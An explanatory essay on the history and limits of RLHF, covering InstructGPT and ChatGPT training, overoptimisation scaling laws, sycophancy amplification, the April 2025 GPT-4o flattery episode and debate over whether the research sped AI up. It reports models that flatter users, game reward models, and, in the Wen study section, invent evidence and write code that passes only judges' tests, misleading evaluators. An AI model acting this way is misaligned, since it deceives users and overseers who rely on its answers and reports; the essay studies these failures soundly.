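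The researchers did not claim that the people whose preferences shaped InstructGPT were the right ones. They wrote that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and suggested that developers might train models that adapt to different groups. Usually only one person judged each comparison, so the data could not show where people disagreed. The researchers thought that when a text mainly affects a minority group, that group's judgements should perhaps count for more than the average labeler's.

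### How ChatGPT's training differed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The announcement, OpenAI (2022), described the training as the same as InstructGPT's, apart from slight differences in data collection. It gave no figures for the amount of data or the number of people involved.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-3 | A GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022 |
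| Example answers | Replies to single prompts | Whole conversations, with one person writing both sides |
| Rankings | Several answers to a prompt | Several versions of one reply, taken from a real conversation with the chatbot |
| Harmful requests | Followed in most cases | Refused in many cases |

The people writing the example conversations could see a model's suggestions while they wrote. OpenAI also converted the InstructGPT data into conversations and mixed it with these examples. It then ran several rounds of ranking and PPO training.

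OpenAI listed faults in ChatGPT that came from its training method. The model was wordy because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, the same bias that Stiennon and colleagues had found in their reward model in 2020. It also stated falsehoods with confidence, and OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training for caution made the model decline questions it could answer. And trainers wrote example answers based on what they knew, although the best answer depends on what the model knows. For example, if a trainer names the winner of an obscure race that the model has never read about, the model may learn to supply a name whether it knows one or not.

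### The people who left

Few of the people who began this work were still at OpenAI when ChatGPT came out. In the announcement, OpenAI thanked dozens of staff, but none of the eight who had written the 2019 paper on GPT-2 and human preferences. Leike was the only one of the 2017 paper's six authors on the list. John Schulman, who had led the development of PPO, was listed first.

Dario Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Chris Olah, Jack Clark and several other former OpenAI employees. Askell joined them. Ouyang and colleagues set the standard that InstructGPT should be helpful, honest and harmless, which they took from a paper Askell had written with her colleagues at Anthropic.

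Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and went on to work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Leike then took over the alignment team. Irving later became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. He no longer held that post by October 2026, when The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reported his view that smarter-than-human AI had about a 50 per cent chance of causing human extinction.

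### Alignment at OpenAI after ChatGPT

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. It aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, partly by building an AI system that could do alignment research. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products, and he joined Anthropic.

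OpenAI reorganised again in July 2026. According to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), its safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, who holds the new post of vice president of research and safety. She was previously head of alignment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

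Outsiders can't easily tell how such changes affect the work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophes, but OpenAI said the team remained.

In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which ran an outside investigation. He said in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that his managers blamed how he had communicated with METR, but he believed he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals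 were related to raising safety concerns.

In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside organisations work from within the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four of them: Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR.

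## What does training on human approval get wrong?

In RLHF, a policy can exploit errors in the reward model. Even a reward model that predicts labelers' approval perfectly will pass on their biases and blind spots.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation experiments had shown that a policy's real quality can fall while its reward keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. Measuring this precisely with people would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

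They then optimised a language model against a proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

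reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is zero for the original policy. α sets how quickly quality improves, and β sets how strongly it later declines. This β is not the strength of a KL penalty. The second curve is probably inaccurate very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Some invented numbers show where the two scores part. Let α be 1 and β be 0.25 for best-of-n, and suppose the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. (In the experiments it rose in roughly a straight line.)

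| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 4.8 | 0 |

When the answer with the highest proxy score is chosen from several, the gold score peaks at d = 2, where its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero. Past that point the proxy score keeps rising but the gold score falls, and choosing among 22,000 answers gives a result no better than choosing among six. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the peak score is 1.36, at a KL divergence (d²) of 7.4, and the gain disappears entirely at a divergence of about 55.

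Gao and colleagues traced the gap between the scores to two kinds of error. The first is random noise, which slows progress but never makes the gold score fall. If a proxy score equals the gold score plus a random error that varies just as much, half of any gain on the proxy comes from that error. The second is error on answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, which can make the gold score fall. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after extra words stop helping.

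One test question was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? From 10 answers, the proxy model picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored far lower. From 30,000, it picked a pothole. The gold model rated the pothole slightly above the sponge, so it too is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. Results on single questions are noisy, and the curves show averages over many.

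Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A policy five times larger did not overoptimise more. The KL penalty limited how far training moved the policy from the original model, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warned that the KL result might depend on their settings.

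Fresh labels should help more. If a team splits the same distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts a score higher by β × d × log k. In the reinforcement learning example, two rounds would raise the peak score of 1.36 to 2.30. This assumes α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test.

They also could not say exactly how the curves depend on the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They compare the problem to picking the largest of many random numbers, where each further draw is less likely to beat the best so far. In their experiments, M went from 600 to 300,000, which raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6, so 500 times as much data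 raises the predicted best gain by about 40 per cent. The result also implies that developers should stop optimizing when the KL divergence reaches a limit that grows only with log M.

The formula fitted well for reward models of three sizes, and it held even when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's choices. But a 70-billion-parameter model supplied all the preferences, and Aouad and colleagues left testing with people for later work. Both studies defined a model's scores as the truth, so neither could measure the harm done when people approve of the wrong thing.

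### How a mild preference for agreement grows

One such harm is sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user or judge at the expense of accuracy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how training can turn a small bias in labelers into a large one in a model.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and labelers who see one answer that agrees and one that corrects the user choose the agreeing answer 62 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model learns to score agreement 0.5 higher. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty. The table shows how often that policy agrees:

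| Original model agrees | Stronger penalty (β = 0.5) | Weaker penalty (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% |

With the weaker penalty, a model that started out agreeing 30 per cent of the time ends up agreeing more often than the labelers preferred. A model that was already confident of the facts changes much less, because it writes few agreeing answers for training to reinforce.

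Shapira and colleagues also proved that, when optimisation is strong, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average, so average rewards can mislead a developer checking for sycophancy. In their experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and this shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting from the reward the smallest penalty for agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising, which would be 0.5 in the example. To apply it, a developer has to be able to tell which user beliefs are false.

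The evidence is mixed on whether labelers prefer answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though they also tended to choose truthful answers.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took a different approach at Meta. They argued that agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong, and had a language model grade both the user's claim and the response. They did this for three public sets of human comparisons:

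| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gaps are small, and often largest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that the data do not support the simple story that people teach models to flatter them. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues argue that the gap on false beliefs is the one that matters, so a dataset with a small average gap can still make a model sycophantic about some subjects.

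### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

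OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. It said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the buttons contributed.

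According to the account, some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave their response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

A trial that measures what users like is poorly suited to detecting a model that has learned to please them. Casper, Davies and colleagues had described the general problem two years earlier in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), writing that if human approval is both the training signal and the test, failures in training and evaluation will tend to occur together.

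OpenAI also found that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found, similarly, that putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Their experiment involved no training, so better training data alone might not remove the effect.

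### Wrong answers that look right

On harder tasks, labelers may not just prefer flattery to an answer they know is right. They don't know the right answer, and training can reward behavior that hides mistakes. In 2017, for example, a simulated hand learned to appear to grasp an object without grasping it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this also happens with text and code, using ordinary training methods and no instruction to deceive.

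In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program that judges had ten minutes to test. The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which answers came from the model trained with RLHF.

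The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on the same kind of question and once with a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. They had noticed that judges mostly relied on a few simple tests, so they instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest ones.

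| | Reading, verdicts on similar questions | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in judges' approval, points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models' answers were correct hardly more often than before. In the first reading experiment, judges did worse than chance after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF, so they were not putting in less effort.

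The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so judges relied on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

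Wen and colleagues then trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, not the learning algorithm. The researchers also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models trained on human approval.

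The models were small by today's standards, with 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were tight. But more time may not be enough. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people with no time limit still missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. They classify this as a fundamental problem that better versions of RLHF can reduce but not remove. Debate is one attempt to help the judge.

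### Whose approval counts

Even judges who make no mistakes may want different things. Casper and colleagues collected figures showing that about half of OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34. They also cite Anthropic's report that 68 per cent of its evaluators were white. OpenAI's screening test helped keep the labels consistent, but it also filtered out people who disagreed with the researchers. Other studies found that ChatGPT's answers became more politically skewed after RLHF, though nobody has established why.

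In three of the main RLHF projects, labelers agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63 and 77 per cent of the time. The standard method treats the remaining disagreement as noise. If it reflects real differences in values, the reward model learns the majority's preferences and the minority's are treated as errors.

Comparisons also discard the strength of people's preferences. In an example from Casper and colleagues, option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 10. The evaluator always rates A correctly but recognises B's value only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise rates it at 0. A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, although B's average rating is 4. Likewise, A wins most comparisons if 60 per cent of people slightly prefer it and 40 per cent badly need B.

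Casper and colleagues thought better recruitment could make labelers more representative, but that no single reward function can represent a diverse society. The Meta results on invalid moral claims suggest that recruitment and instructions matter, since Community Alignment was designed to capture diverse values and Chatbot Arena was not. But the two groups of labelers also judged different conversations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who they were.

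### Feedback from models and written principles

Developers have since added several other sources of training signal, some of which replace part of the human work. In December 2022 Anthropic published a method called constitutional AI. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites the answer. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. A model then uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace human judgements about harm in training a reward model. In the original version, people still compared answers for helpfulness.

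People can inspect written principles, and a model can apply them to millions of answers cheaply, but the model doing the judging can also be biased. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model against scoring rules that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasising a value had produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing it down. The researchers had chosen these values to provoke the problem, and values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

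### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from the comparisons alone. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂ to the same prompt x, it trains the policy π to reduce

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−s))], where s = β × [log(π(y₁ | x) / ρ(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / ρ(y₂ | x))]

Here ρ is the original model and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Before training, s is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer three times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, and β is 0.5, then s rises to 0.90 and the loss falls to 0.34.

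DPO learns from the same human choices as RLHF, so it inherits their biases, and it also overoptimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, and found that they followed the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the overoptimisation.

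### Training on stated policies

In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a way to teach a model the text of its rules. A model reasons through requests and answers them with the relevant safety policy in its prompt. A second model, which also has the policy, discards poor examples. Developers then fine-tune the model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason from them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the policy supplies the reward. People have to write the policy, but not write or rank the answers.

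A policy doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so the reward doesn't depend on human judgment. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made this approach widely known in January 2025 with its R1 model. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics or programming problem, and a program checks each result or runs tests on the code. Training then subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score. If three of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.375, so each right one gets +0.625 and each wrong one gets −0.375, before any rescaling.

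Wen and colleagues' models trained on true correctness suggest why this helps, since a program that compares final answers does not reward a confident tone. Shapira and colleagues add that if a verifier favours agreement, its designer has specified it badly, whereas a reward model that favours agreement may accurately reflect its labelers' preferences. Checkable rewards can also fail, as with the models that cheat on coding tests. The programming model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned its tricks from a reward based on only two easy tests.

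A program can't grade the answers to most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as advice or a piece of writing. DeepSeek itself used reward models for general requests in a later stage of R1's training.

### How much human comparison is left?

In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that it first fine-tunes a model on good answers written by people or by existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals covered whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. OpenAI did not publish the weight of each signal. No large laboratory is known to have published what share of its 2026 training came from human comparisons.

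Human comparisons are still used in training. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues wrote that the stage after pretraining typically involves learning a model of users' preferences, either explicitly, as in RLHF, or implicitly, as in DPO. A published figure for the share of comparisons made by people would be hard to interpret, because a model that judges answers in place of people may itself have learned from human comparisons.

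## Did this research reduce the risk from AI or speed AI up?

The researchers who developed RLHF wanted to make powerful AI safer, but the method also helped to turn language models into a huge business. People who worry about the same risks still disagree about whether the work did more good than harm. Much of the argument dates from early 2023, when Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged him in the comments. Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, returned to the subject in 2026 with *What just happened?*

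### Christiano's case for the work

Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected this to run into trouble, because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and a system might behave well only until it is too powerful to stop. But before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they took no interest in these deeper difficulties. He worked on RLHF partly to overcome that objection.

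He found it "hard to productively work on more challenging alignment problems without first implementing basic solutions". A researcher who warns that RLHF won't fix some future failure will persuade few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen the failure. Once RLHF exists, others can test how serious the problem is. Like RLHF, debate and recursive reward modeling need a reward learned from a judge whose time is limited.

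Christiano also wanted safety researchers to become good at engineering. Yudkowsky often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice, but some were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the judges. If safety researchers avoided every problem whose solution might make AI more useful, they would have little experience when they needed to carry out a plan.

He wrote that each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure, and he did not claim that every improvement to RLHF is progress on alignment.

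### Habryka's objection

Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He said he had spent two years telling people that the method was "pushing on commercialization bottlenecks", meaning it removed obstacles to selling language models. He believed ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research.

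Habryka recalled Christiano once arguing that RLHF was unlikely to matter much commercially, because otherwise companies would already have put more people on it. Habryka said he might have the details wrong. Christiano replied that his team had worked on RLHF before it was a big deal commercially, and that others would have worked on it once it mattered.

Christiano had a different explanation for ChatGPT's success. The public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. ChatGPT was easy to try and trained to hold a conversation, so millions of people noticed at once. He thought this would have happened sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out.

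### How much did RLHF add?

Christiano claimed that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Habryka doubted this because he thought it would have been much harder to write examples that kept a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano blamed those failures on weaker underlying models.

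Christiano compared two OpenAI models that came from a GPT-3.5 base model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and thought the difference was small. A commenter who used OpenAI's models most days agreed, and had noticed a much bigger improvement between the original GPT-3 and 002. But 002 is a poor example of a model without human feedback, because OpenAI had fine-tuned it on model answers that human reviewers rated highest. The comparison therefore mostly tests what a reward model and PPO add to that simpler use of human judgement. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data.

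OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments give a better test. The largest RLHF model beat a supervised model of the same size in nearly three out of four comparisons, a clear but not overwhelming gain. Ngo relies on a more dramatic result, the smallest InstructGPT model's win over a model more than 100 times its size. He says the larger model had been fine-tuned with supervised learning, but OpenAI was describing a win over plain GPT-3, so the result shows the combined effect of supervised training and RLHF.

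A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about how often it gives bad answers than about its average quality. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to make bad ones less frequent. The main evidence is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened some of its early users in February 2023. Habryka called the chatbot "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF had mattered a great deal.

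His argument depended on a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Ngo later stated this as fact without giving a source. Even if the guess is right, Sydney may have been a badly trained supervised model. Another commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in a way that 002 and LaMDA, a Google chatbot also trained without RLHF, did not. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted text online for it to find. Habryka predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix Sydney, and was willing to bet that more supervised training alone would leave it with far worse failures than ChatGPT's.

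Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, thought most of the excitement about ChatGPT came from its free and convenient chat window. She guessed that a model trained by imitation and other improvised methods would have impressed journalists and investors about as much. 002 supports her view, because it had been available for months and already had most of the improvement. But another commenter, who had found 002 unimpressive in small Turing tests, noticed on ChatGPT's first day that it was much better at conversation.

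The release dates can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the chat interface, because text-davinci-003, which brought RLHF to GPT-3.5, came out only a few days before ChatGPT. The comparisons support Christiano's view that supervised training would have produced a useful chatbot. They are much weaker evidence that such a chatbot would have been safe enough for a large company to keep online.

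### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano was sure that others would have invented RLHF or something equally good anyway. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3's success, would have done so. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted that such an argument would have stopped him, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

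Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced. He wrote that no such laboratory had set one up between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. He put the gap between the releases at a year and a half, but GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, so it was nearly two and a half years.

DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF and published two months before ChatGPT, is not a clear counterexample, because Irving led the project after moving from OpenAI. According to Ngo, Irving also helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, in 2020, when the laboratory's leaders were more interested in agents in virtual worlds. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said of Sparrow, "I thought it wouldn't work because just using RL seemed too easy".

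Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes a similar connection there. Schulman was then working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. He presented it partly as alignment research, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined him. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo therefore thinks that the people who justified their work by saying someone else would do it were mostly referring to one another.

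This evidence weakens Christiano's argument without refuting it. The idea of training on human judgements was certainly available elsewhere. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* traces it to TAMER, which is years older than OpenAI. Other groups were also teaching models to follow instructions without RLHF, by fine-tuning them on collections such as FLAN and T0. But until chatbots began to make money, nobody outside the safety researchers' circle had an equally strong reason to pay for human comparisons. After that, others would probably have copied the method quickly, but we can't tell from the record how long the first step would have taken.

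The argument also reduces the credit the researchers can claim, because if others would soon have developed RLHF, its benefits would soon have come too. The remaining benefit is the head start on the next methods, which by Christiano's own account was worth little while GPT-3 was too weak for most of them.

### Days, weeks or months

Christiano and Habryka both estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of these events, but they were often estimating different things.

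| Cause | Who made the estimate | How much sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| A lasting 2–5 per cent rise in AI investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano called the first figure a wild guess. He supposed that he was among the 100 people who had sped AI up the most, but not among the top 10, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent. At 0.3 per cent, four years of work would bring AI forward by just over four days.

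Habryka guessed that the world would invest between $200 billion and $500 billion in AI in 2023. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, came from new products. ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 per cent of the variation from new products to be responsible for $10 billion, which seemed reasonable to him for by far the biggest AI product in years. When analysts reported that it was the fastest-growing consumer application in history, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

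Christiano at first thought the $10 billion claim was absurd because he had a much narrower kind of investment in mind. Once Habryka explained what he was counting, Christiano was willing to accept a rise of 2 to 5 per cent. Habryka then argued that this money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as important. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more drastically.

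That multiplier accounts for most of the disagreement. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 4 weeks by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 20 weeks, which includes Habryka's whole estimate. Neither had data to show what the multiplier should be.

The release of GPT-4 about 15 weeks after ChatGPT gives a rough check on the top of Habryka's range. If GPT-4 would have alerted the public to AI just as effectively, ChatGPT brought that moment forward by 15 weeks, and powerful AI probably by less, since research continued in the meantime. An estimate that high can therefore be right only if ChatGPT did more than reveal early what GPT-4 would have revealed anyway.

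These figures also cover ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which would make the method's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano's estimate would be much smaller, because he thought a chatbot trained only with supervised learning would have had nearly the same effect.

They also disagreed about how much the lost time mattered. Christiano didn't consider losing a week a major harm, because few people had been doing much to reduce the risk in 2018. Habryka worried more about the number of companies in the race than about the timing. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the smaller laboratories and expected their rivalry to make regulation harder. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome regulation that burdens their smaller competitors, and that sudden advances might make the public want more regulation.

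### Is it better to go faster early?

Christiano had a further reason not to worry about speed. He argued that if developers held back RLHF, people would underestimate what language models could do, then rush to invest when they found out, a situation he called an "overhang". He thought it would be considerably safer if the first AI system able to transform society cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because a project that is already expensive is harder to scale up suddenly. He also expected safety researchers to do most of their useful work on systems close to the dangerous ones, which they could not do until such systems existed.

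Ngo thinks overhang arguments can justify speeding up almost anything. Normally, work done earlier leaves people time to do more later. Overhang arguments depend on something else, such as the supply of chips, limiting progress when the easy gains run out. But people who accept these arguments can always accelerate one part of AI development and assume that another part will limit progress.

His example is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told him in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang of unused computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power. Ngo also cites a figure that AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, which suggests that money can overcome much of the shortage.

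The overhang argument could still be right in particular cases. But nobody can observe what would have happened if progress had been slower, and the growth in spending since 2023 doesn't suggest that early progress left less room for later progress. The argument therefore only weakly supports the claim that RLHF did little harm.

### The stronger charge

Christiano thought the more serious charge was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models. Ngo makes this charge in detail, pointing out that Amodei, whose case for larger models rested partly on safety research, led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics chips. Ngo also thinks that the Amodei team's paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, did a lot to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible.

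Ngo believes that Irving supported making the models larger and that Christiano opposed it inside OpenAI. Christiano told Ngo that he had not favoured scaling up GPT-2, but a recent history of DeepMind lists Christiano among those who did. Ngo still faults Christiano for not criticising OpenAI in public, arguing that his reputation made the company's strategy look safer. Ngo says that he himself and most of OpenAI's other alignment researchers behaved no better.

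This charge is stronger because larger models enabled much more than chatbots, including the later work on coding and autonomous agents. It is also harder to measure. Christiano's estimate of a few days includes his own part in early language model training, but not Amodei's, which was surely greater. Ngo gives no figure, but he thinks other laboratories would eventually have built large language models because computing keeps getting cheaper. He disagrees on this with the journalist Karen Hao, whose history of OpenAI he discusses.

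*The Artificiality of Alignment*, an outside critique published in The Gradient, argues that researchers who believed they were preventing human extinction were in practice "building a product that people will pay for". It adds that treating this commercial work as a grand mission helps to create the dangers, real or imagined, that the researchers fear. Christiano might reply that a system which does what people want is also easier to sell, so commercial success doesn't show that the research was useless for safety. That is reasonable for chatbots, but commercial incentives give a company little reason to pay for safety measures that customers don't notice.

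### Does RLHF hide problems?

Apart from the question of speed, some critics worry that RLHF trains a model to avoid behavior that looks bad but can miss bad behavior that looks fine. If a developer trains away the visible problems, the underlying fault may remain and become harder to find.

Christiano accepted that RLHF can have this effect but thought it would help researchers more than it hindered them. He argued that they can still train models without RLHF, or let a weak judge supervise a model and have a stronger judge check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading its supervisor. He also argued that without RLHF, developers would cover up the same faults with cruder methods.

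The 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues supports both sides. RLHF made the models' mistakes harder to spot, as critics had feared. But the researchers could measure this effect only because they knew the correct answers, as Christiano had suggested. Developers often don't have those answers, so the experiment is more reassuring to scientists than to anyone deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

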